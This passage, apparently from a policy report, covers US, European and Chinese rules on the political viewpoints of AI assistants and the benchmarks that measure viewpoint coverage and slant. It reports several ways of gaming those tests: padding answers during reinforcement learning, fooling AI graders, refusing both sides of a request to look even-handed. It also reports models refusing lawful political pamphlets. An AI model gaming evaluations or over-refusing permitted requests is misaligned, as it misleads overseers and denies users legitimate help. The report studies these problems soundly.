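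Scholars disagree about how strongly people choose news to match their politics. *Exposure to partisan news and its impact on social polarization* (2024) summarises the view that few people see partisan news and that those who do already have extreme views. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, reply that people also form viewing habits for non-political reasons and so end up watching channels whose slant they do not fully share. About one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month.

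Convenience can influence which news people watch. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the fact that Fox News sits at different positions in the channel line-ups of different cable systems, for reasons unrelated to local politics. Position alone changed how much people watched, and an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. This is encouraging for a rule about default answers, since many users will probably take whatever the assistant offers first, but the same tendency would also help a company that wants to slant those answers.

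Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Italy, where public television news moved to the right after Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition took over the national government in 2001. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that viewers responded by changing which news programme they watched. This offset only part of the rightward shift in the news they saw, so some of the new slant reached people who had not asked for it. A change towards balance could work the same way, although a mandate that bound every AI assistant would leave users fewer alternatives than Italian viewers had.

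Software can also reduce people's exposure to opposing views. Levy found that Facebook showed people far fewer posts from outlets they had agreed to follow when those outlets leaned the other way, probably because its system was predicting what they would enjoy. An assistant that learns from users' reactions could leave out opposing views for the same reason, even if neither the user nor the company chose this.

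Stray and colleagues have the best recent evidence on whether people tolerate added material. Users who saw more varied news reported a worse experience of social media, by 0.068 standard deviations. So did users whose feeds included posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position. Across the five versions of the altered feed, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These changes were small. However, the browser extension that altered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, where anyone who disliked the new feed could still use the old one.

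## Government rules on the viewpoints of AI systems

Since July 2025, American officials have used their power over AI companies to make rules about the politics of AI assistants. These rules target slant that a company builds into its assistant, and an assistant could satisfy all of them without ever presenting a second view.

### Terms for the models that agencies buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for the large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and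 its developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

An executive order instructs agencies, not companies. That December, the White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, turned the two principles into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Any agency that now seeks bids for a language model must write the principles into the contract.

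Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, and the technical summaries known as model or system cards. They also have to give users a way to report answers that break the principles, although a general inbox is enough. For a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency can also request the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything), the results of bias tests, and a list of changes the company made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, including American states and foreign countries.

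OMB told agencies to treat the requirements as material to payment, so that an agency can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and set up a process for staff to report bad answers. Unlike the fairness doctrine, which had no expiry date, the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

None of these rules requires an assistant to present several views. Suppose a federal transport agency buys an assistant and an employee asks whether cities should expand car-free streets. If the assistant argues for broad expansion because its developer trained it to prefer that position, it breaks the neutrality principle. It complies if it sets out all three positions, describes existing car-free schemes without discussing whether to expand them, or politely declines to answer. A vendor who wants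 to avoid complaints has good reason to choose description or refusal.

The order also gives vendors a hint about which complaints to expect. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two digital-rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that Trump listed the ideas he objects to, among them critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. The budget office's memo reads as even-handed and leaves out the list, but vendors will have read both documents.

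### One department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its purchasing officials, includes a clause for them to insert in contracts. Under this clause, a contractor's AI system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour.

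The clause goes further than Trump's order, which prohibited only judgments that developers encode on purpose. It also covers unintended bias, such as bias a model picked up from its training text, so the department can judge the answers without having to prove intent.

The neutral default applies unless the user explicitly requests a particular perspective. This exemption allows for steerable pluralism, but an assistant that remembered an employee's politics and quietly adjusted its answers would probably fall outside it, because the employee had not explicitly asked for that perspective.

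Contractors must test their own systems for ideological bias, using test suites that the government approves and, where feasible, paired prompts (the same request, put once from each political side). They must normally check again every year, and the department sees a summary of the results if it asks for one. They must also give notice before they change training data or moderation settings in a way that could affect neutrality. American television stations similarly judged for themselves whether their cartoons were educational, and some listed *Duck Tales* as educational.

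The penalties are much quicker than a broadcasting regulator's. If the department reasonably concludes that a contractor has failed to comply, it sends a notice and sets a period for correction, at the contractor's expense. After that, without having to win a case first, it can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, and record the failure in the evaluations that agencies consult when they award new contracts.

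One weakness of the clause is that its two principles can conflict, and it has no rule for deciding between them. If an employee asks whether vaccines cause autism, a truthful answer disfavours a viewpoint. Ofcom deals with this by testing whether a matter is "broadly settled". The Energy Department has no such test. A sensible official would put accuracy first, but a cautious contractor might add false balance to be safe.

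The clause's other weakness is that it exempts products in which AI is a minor element, such as Word and Excel. For now, it also exempts the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said that basic research raised complications and that further guidance would follow.

### Hidden slant as consumer deception

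Purchasing rules don't govern the chatbots that the public uses, so officials have turned to consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading their customers.

Missouri made the first attempt to police the viewpoints of AI systems. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which several chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism and some had put Trump last. He demanded records that might explain the result and suggested that the companies could be deceiving consumers. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so Bailey had no correct order to compare the answers with. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents, so refusing to answer, the easiest defence against a complaint of bias, did not protect the company.

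In December 2025 Trump signed a second order, aimed at state regulation of AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and the commerce secretary to identify those that make models alter "truthful outputs". It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain how existing law applied to AI. The FTC responded by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, by two votes to none.

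The FTC says AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows, and that users reasonably believe this. It argues that a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal has therefore misled them, and Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. In a passage that the think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes, the agency says that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives in requests to AI systems".

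*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the FTC's main example of deception, a company that trains its model to distort the answer to a factual question to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary errors, such as a court case the model invents because of the technology's limits, are not deceptive in themselves, but the company may have deceived people if it lied about how often such errors happen.

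The FTC's other examples include changing answers in response to political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. The agency presumably had pressure from the left in mind, but the wording also covers pressure from Missouri. If Google had quietly moved Trump up the ranking after Bailey's letter, it would have done what the FTC describes.

A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system is for. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), it would have to do so clearly and more than once, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the system's objective departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

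So a company could lawfully train an assistant to favour car-free streets, as long as it kept telling users so. This would be external pluralism with labels. It would address hidden steering, one of the main threats to epistemic autonomy, more directly than a viewpoint mandate would. But it would not supply missing reasons, since a user who knows that an assistant favours car-free streets still hasn't heard about the exemption for disabled drivers.

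The theory also works best for facts. If a company trains its assistant to give false crime figures, the FTC can compare the answer with official statistics. Nobody can check an answer about whether cleaner air matters more than shopkeepers' income in this way, and these are the kinds of questions on which people want balance.

### Objections from the left, the right and the states

Much of the proposal concerns state law. Colorado passed an AI act meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and revised it in May 2026. The FTC fears that a developer who faces liability under such a law will alter its model's answers without telling users. Complying with the state law would then be no defence. Rozen and Godoy (2026) write in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could be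 breaking federal law. The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's act appeared to coerce companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) filed an objection on these grounds. It reads the draft as an attempt to hold companies liable for trying to obey state laws against discrimination. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment for 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia, which suggests the opposition the FTC could face if it tried to override a state.

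Free-market groups share the FTC's concerns about state AI laws but are wary of federal regulation of AI speech. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws nationwide and agrees that a patchwork of state rules would hurt developers, since a company generally cannot build fifty versions of one model. But R Street also objects to federal "algorithmic speech-policing". The libertarian Cato Institute likewise agrees with the FTC that state laws raise free-speech problems, and urges the agency to use its own powers with restraint.

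If companies find it impractical to build a separate model for each state, as R Street argues, they might not build one for federal agencies either, and the federal purchasing terms could then shape the assistants everybody uses. The budget office lets vendors avoid this by adding government-only instructions to a common model.

The fullest criticism comes from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which argue that there is no unaltered model for a company to depart from. After its first round of training, a model only continues text and is no use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one by rewarding some answers over others, and each reward reflects someone's preference. An agency that accuses a company of "steering" therefore needs an idea of how the model would have answered otherwise, and on a political question that idea will itself be political.

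The groups also dispute the FTC's claim about what consumers expect, for which it cites no survey. Its footnotes quote xAI advertising its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe, accurate and secure. These different promises suggest that buyers can already tell that assistants have different aims. A future commission could also use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

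The missing baseline is a strong argument against broad enforcement, but it does not support everything the groups want. If a company advertised impartiality while instructing its trainers in internal emails to make a presidential candidate look dishonest, the FTC could show deception without defining neutrality. Sayyed (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. He accepts that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a system has objectives they would not expect. He thinks parts of the draft rest on settled law and others depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

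Even a final statement would not have the force of law. It would set out how the FTC intends to use Section 5, and the agency would still have to persuade a court in each case. The statement appears to remain a proposal. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a site that tracks regulation, lists processing them as the next stage. By autumn the agency was busy with a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over AI agents that had operated outside their test environments, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

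A draft can still influence companies, as the fairness doctrine did despite producing few rulings. A developer that reads the statement in July can tell its staff to be careful about race without waiting for the final text.

### Whether an AI answer is protected speech

American law treats the government differently depending on whether it is buying, policing fraud or telling private speakers what to include. The government has wide freedom as a buyer, and the three digital-rights groups concede that the 2025 order may well be lawful when applied to its own purchases. They object to applying the same ideas to everyone else.

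The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large social media platforms from suppressing conservative views. The Texas law forbade platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed such as Facebook's. Relying on the *Miami Herald* case, it said that a platform that chooses which posts to include and how to arrange them is making its own expressive product, much as a newspaper editor does.

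Texas argued that it wanted a better balance of views. The majority answered that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression." A viewpoint mandate has that same aim, so if the reasoning in *Moody* covers AI answers, courts would almost certainly strike down an American mandate.

It is unclear whether the First Amendment covers the output of AI systems. One argument that it does is that courts have protected computer code, search results and video games, and a video game's output also depends on what the user does. Another is that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it, so it hardly matters whether a chatbot can be a speaker.

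The speech in *Moody*, however, came from people, and platform employees had written the policies for sorting it. The majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether the answer would change if a platform let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful, since it might then be hard to find a human choice behind each removal. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But developers write detailed policies for their assistants, and an answer that follows such a policy looks more like the editorial choice in *Moody* than like a feed based only on users' behaviour.

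Supporters of regulation have narrower arguments that do not depend on this question. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, and the FTC would probably say that it is policing advertising, not answers. Courts also let governments require companies to disclose facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a duty to publish system prompts might pass that test, since the text already exists and companies would not have to declare an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some transparency of this kind. Publishing system prompts would reveal whether a company instructs its assistant to favour one party, but not whether the assistant acquired a preference in training, which no system prompt records.

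*Red Lion* is the obvious precedent for a full mandate, but it relies on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and a court would have to extend it to companies that use none. One argument for extending it, which has some force, is that making an assistant add a view takes nothing away from the listener, whereas making it drop one does. But *Miami Herald* rejected a similar duty to add speech. Limited space is a weaker objection for assistants than for newspapers because an AI answer has no fixed length, though the incentive to stay silent is the same.

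### Rules in Europe and China

European constitutions leave more room for pluralism rules, but the best-known rules, Britain's impartiality duty and France's speaking-time rules, apply to broadcasters and not to AI assistants. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but it does not require them to make the machine present several views.

Germany's State Media Treaty of 2020 comes closer to a duty to present several viewpoints. It covers "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and display other people's journalism. Intermediaries with great influence over what people see may not systematically disadvantage particular news outlets without good reason, and must explain in general terms how they select and rank content. These rules protect publishers' access to an audience but don't require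 that any one reader get a balanced selection. The treaty's definition of intermediaries also excludes services that combine journalism into a single offering of their own, and an assistant that merges ten articles into one answer arguably does that.

China regulates viewpoints most directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. This is the opposite of a duty to present several viewpoints, since the law specifies which view must prevail. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* compares AI laws in Brazil, China, the EU, India, South Korea and the United States. Earlier work by the same group found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech, and that some models had become more open by April 2025.

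### Assistants that refuse to criticise some governments

One country's restrictions might affect people elsewhere, because the same few models serve much of the world. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, looked for this effect in ten commercial models, including some of Meta's own (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The others came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

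The board asked each model for critical material, such as protest flyers and poems, about governments and their leaders. It used rankings by Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, to choose five countries that restrict speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) (Suzor, *An Export We Don't Want*). On average the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles, but not against Thailand's king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader (AP, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, 2026).

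A campaigner in London who wants a leaflet about Cambodia gets less help than one who wants a leaflet about Downing Street, although British law allows both. The board calls this an infringement of free speech "by proxy". The models ran mostly on servers in the United States, so local blocking in Bangkok or Riyadh is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

The Oversight Board says the causes are unclear. Training data is one possibility. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that the text companies use to train models includes Chinese state media, which can influence the models' answers about China. That would explain flattering answers better than refusals, and it would not explain the results for Thailand. The board also found that when models did give opinions on governments, they were more likely to support the permissive ones, which would be surprising if propaganda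 were the cause. Caution seems a more likely explanation. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, and a model trained to keep users out of legal trouble might learn to avoid the subject everywhere. Ten countries are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the two groups differ in much more than their speech laws.

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, compares the study with the FTC's proposal, and contrasts the agency's speculative worry about scheming companies with a problem that the board had documented. The American rules would only partly address that problem. Paired tests under the Energy Department's clause would reveal the difference if they included one pamphlet about Trump and another about Xi Jinping, but most tests of political bias compare American parties. The budget office's disclosure terms would expose a change that a company made to satisfy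 a foreign government, but not behavior the model acquired by accident. A duty to present several viewpoints might do no better, because when an assistant declines to write the pamphlet, there is no answer in which to balance viewpoints.

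## Measuring how many viewpoints an AI answer covers

A viewpoint mandate needs a test that a regulator can apply to an AI answer and that a company can run beforehand. Broadcasting regulators mostly measured airtime and counted songs, and when Arcom wanted to judge opinions, its staff had to watch 168 hours of television. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have published several tests for AI answers, but the tests measure different things, so an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

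### Coverage and validity

The obvious measure of Overton pluralism is how much of the range of views an answer includes. Wu and Bodhwani explain why that measure needs a companion. They compare the views people hold on a question with the views in the answer:

Coverage = human-held views that the answer includes ÷ all human-held views

Validity = human-held views that the answer includes ÷ all views in the answer

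Suppose people in a city hold five views on car-free streets: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, keep current access, charge cars by the hour, or reopen the streets to all traffic. One AI answer gives four of these views and one that nobody holds, such as banning ambulances too. Another gives ten views, including these five.

| Answer | Views in it | Human-held views in it | Coverage | Validity |
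|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Four real views, one invented | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long list | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The long list scores highest on coverage, although half of it is made up, while the one-sided answer gets a perfect score on validity. A law would have to combine the two scores, and the ranking depends on how they are weighted. A simple average puts the five-view answer ahead of the long list, by 0.8 to 0.75. If coverage counted double, the long list would win by 0.83 to 0.8.

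Somebody also has to remove duplicates. If the second answer stated each of its four real views twice and the checker missed the repetition, its validity would rise from 0.8 to 0.89 without the reader learning anything more. Refusals have no defined validity, so a regulator who averaged validity would have to leave them out, and an assistant could keep its average high by declining hard questions.

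### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Using the formulas requires knowing which views people hold. To find out, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues surveyed 1,208 Americans for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). The sample matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. They chose 60 questions whose answers depend on values. Fifteen were political, on subjects such as tariffs and gun control, and 45 were about everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

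Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view in a sentence or two, then rated how well answers from eight AI models represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one view. An answer covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of views covered, averaged over all questions.

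The eight models scored between 0.35 (Google's Gemma 3) and 0.42 (DeepSeek V3), compared with 0.17 for an answer that satisfied a single group on every question. All eight models' answers pooled together scored only 0.69, counting a view as covered if any one of the answers satisfied the group.

Newer models do not seem to be much better. On the political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the original eight, at 0.36. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. Those three scores came from an automated judge.

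A low score on OvertonBench does not necessarily mean that an answer left views out. The test measures whether people feel represented, which is harder to achieve than including their view. On gun control, the software found six groups. The o4-mini model satisfied two of them, and the other seven models satisfied none. Those seven models' answers are unlikely to have left out every view. More likely, they mentioned the main positions too briefly, or in words that the people who hold them would not have used. A token sentence would probably fail OvertonBench, so this strictness would be useful in a legal test.

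Measured coverage also depends on how the software divides opinion into groups. On the political questions, the number of groups ranged from three, on transgender rights, to 19, on firing government workers. About 60 people answered the question about government workers, and GPT-4.1 satisfied four groups that together made up two-thirds of them. The remaining 15 groups shared about 20 people, so most of those groups must have contained only one person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which introduced the idea of Overton pluralism, calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A group of one person in 60 is too small to meet the second condition.

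Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it. This version has the opposite weakness. An assistant that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. A company could have beaten those seven by training its assistant to please the largest group and ignore everyone else.

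The choice of questions also changes the ranking. The o4-mini model came first on the political questions and second to last on the everyday ones, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the everyday ones. If a mandate covered only political questions, the regulator would find very different models in violation than if it covered all contested questions.

### When software does the judging

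Testing eight models took more than a thousand people, and companies release new models every few months, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether software could replace the participants. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question, and asked it to predict the person's rating of the remaining answer.

The AI judge's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the ratings that the participant had given the other seven answers was almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.70 points. The correlation with people's individual ratings was 0.66 for the AI judge and 0.64 for the simple average.

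The study emphasises a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from people and from the judge, but that figure comes from replacing the human ratings of one model at a time while keeping those of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. For example, the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Some reshuffling was likely because the human scores were close together, but a regulator would also be comparing close scores.

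Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge only as an inexpensive first filter and having people make the final assessment, which seems right. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), another test of how well models handle arguments, gives a further reason for caution. It found that leading models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread sentences in which a writer concedes a point to the other side. A judge with those faults would give padded answers too much credit and could count "although some residents object" as a second viewpoint.

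### Slant and approval

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people compare pairs of AI answers to political questions and judge whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. This perceived lean is closer to what most people mean by bias, and a score near zero means that people see none.

An answer can avoid slant without covering many viewpoints. A bland paragraph on car-free streets that says cities must weigh many factors would strike most readers as neutral, even if it never mentioned disabled drivers. On the seven models and 15 questions that both studies used, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage, meaning that models that covered more views tended to look more slanted. With only seven models this could easily be chance, though o4-mini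 covered the most views and people ranked it among the most slanted. If the pattern is real, a law requiring several viewpoints would push companies toward answers that a law against slant would discourage.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a neutral answer by how much each side of an issue approves of it. The definition excludes any answer if another possible answer would get more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one that both sides approve of most nearly equally. The definition doesn't depend on party labels, a list of views or a left-right scale, so it could work in any country where researchers can find out what the sides are.

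The test covered 20 issues where Americans disagree about values, including abortion and school vouchers. Each issue had ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and each question had eight answers. Five were ordinary answers from five AI models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans then gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

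| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
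| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. On average, each side rated it only about six points lower than an answer that argued that side's case. This is the best evidence so far that a simple format can satisfy both sides. Grok's ordinary answers were nearly as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, so evenness alone is a poor target.

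On some issues, balanced answers lost more approval than the average. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for their own side's answer, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on cutting police budgets. Some participants objected to seeing the other side at all. One wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval was also lower when the user's question was angry, which is when a duty of balance would matter most.

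Approval only indirectly measures what a mandate is meant to achieve. Participants also rated whether the answers were fair, unbiased and inclusive of their own view, and all these ratings rose and fell together, so people seem to have been reporting one general feeling about each answer. This also casts some doubt on OvertonBench, which relies on a single rating of whether people feel represented. The balanced answers also presented only two sides. An answer with one paragraph for expanding car-free streets and one against could win high approval from both camps while leaving out the exemption for disabled drivers.

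### The companies' own tests

AI companies already test their assistants for political bias, and a regulator might want to adopt their methods. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused.

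Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of pairs even-handedly, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. But the highest rate Anthropic reported for acknowledging opposing views was only 46% of answers, by Opus 4.1. A model that writes two equally persuasive one-sided essays is even-handed, and because it has done what both users asked, it also shows steerable pluralism. The test measures whether an assistant favours a side across many users, but it is a poor measure of how many views each user hears. The paired tests in the Energy Department's contract clause have the same limit.

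Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader and checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two AI models can agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A company could game the test by training its assistant to write such answers.

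The choice of grader can change the result substantially. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's procedure to 11 models in 16 languages. Three AI judges from different developers graded the same pairs of texts, and the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. If a law set the pass mark at 90%, the same answers would be legal or illegal depending on which judge the regulator picked. The judges agreed that the worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change. Where the main judge found an imbalance, it nearly always favoured the side that supported the policy. A regulator could therefore use such a test to find weak spots, but not to set penalties.

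OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It puts about 500 questions to a model, covering 100 topics, each in five versions that run from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader, GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
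- presenting opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another;
- refusing without good reason.

The fourth is the closest thing to a viewpoint mandate in any company's test, and it exempts answers where the user asked for only one side. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than its predecessors. Bias appeared mainly on emotionally charged questions, and strongly worded liberal ones had the largest effect. The company also ran the grader on a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. The share of political answers that showed bias would be much more useful to a regulator.

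OpenAI, like Anthropic, used one of its own models to grade the answers. OpenAI's detailed results are for American English, and its test excludes answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant. Anthropic's test also concentrates on American politics, and it covers single answers to short requests. Neither company's published results show how an assistant behaves twenty messages into an argument. Both companies have since replaced the models they tested.

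Stray and colleagues criticise such tests as opaque, limited to the American left and right, and lacking human evaluation. The criticism about the American left and right is correct. The other two are less fair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions and compared its graders with people. However, publishing a test also lets other companies train on it.

### Training a model to raise its score

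A company facing a legal target would train its assistant to meet it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) shows how this could work using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The training used thousands of everyday moral situations, each with at least five reference views. The model wrote several answers to each situation, and every answer contained a list of views followed by a readable summary. A second program compared the meaning of the listed views with the reference views and paired the closest matches one to one, so two versions of the same opinion could not both earn credit for one reference view. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views it matched, up to 0.3 for listing views that differed from one another,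 and up to 0.2 for using the right format.

On the researchers' own test, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 27.3 when simply instructed to give several perspectives and 47.2 after training. The much larger GPT-5.4, given the same kind of instruction, scored 39.2. The gain was smaller on OvertonBench, where the views came from other people and a different program judged the answers. There, training raised the small model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, compared with 0.441 for GPT-5.4. Training improved the score by 73% on the test that resembled the training material and by 27% on the one that did not. Some of the improvement carried over, but a regulator that saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how much.

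The experiment also produced a clear case of gaming. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct views, the answers kept getting longer during training, but coverage hardly changed. The answers grew because a longer list has more chances of matching a reference view. Their length stabilized when the reward was restored.

That fix addresses repeated views but not invented ones, because the reward has no validity term. In the car-free streets example, the ten-view answer would get the full reward, since it matches all five real views and its five invented ones differ from each other. Adding a validity term would be straightforward, but it would also discourage the assistant from giving any view missing from the official list, including a good new one.

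Token mentions are harder to prevent. A program that checks for similar meaning may count an objection as covered if one sentence says that shopkeepers worry about losing trade, which would tell the user that the objection exists but not whether it is a good one. A company could also label a mild version of its preferred position as the opposing view, much as stations relabelled cartoons as educational. Asking people whether they feel represented is the best protection against both tricks, but it is too slow and expensive to do for every model.

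A refusal scores zero on coverage, so a coverage test discourages refusals if the regulator counts them. But in the version of the paired test that Amayuelas and colleagues used, the judge treats two matching refusals as even-handed. Their models refused to argue against a policy almost three times as often as they refused to argue for it. A company could correct that imbalance by helping with both requests or by declining both. Declining costs less and carries less legal risk, so this test would encourage a chilling effect.

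A company can train its assistant to behave well on known questions. OvertonBench has 60 questions, Stray and colleagues published their 200 prompts, and Anthropic's 1,350 pairs are public. The government would presumably keep its questions secret, but it would still have to vary their wording a great deal. Amayuelas and colleagues had models argue for a policy, argue against it and write about it neutrally, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two. Differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, accounted for 88% of the variation, so a handful of questions is a poor guide to how an assistant treats a subject.

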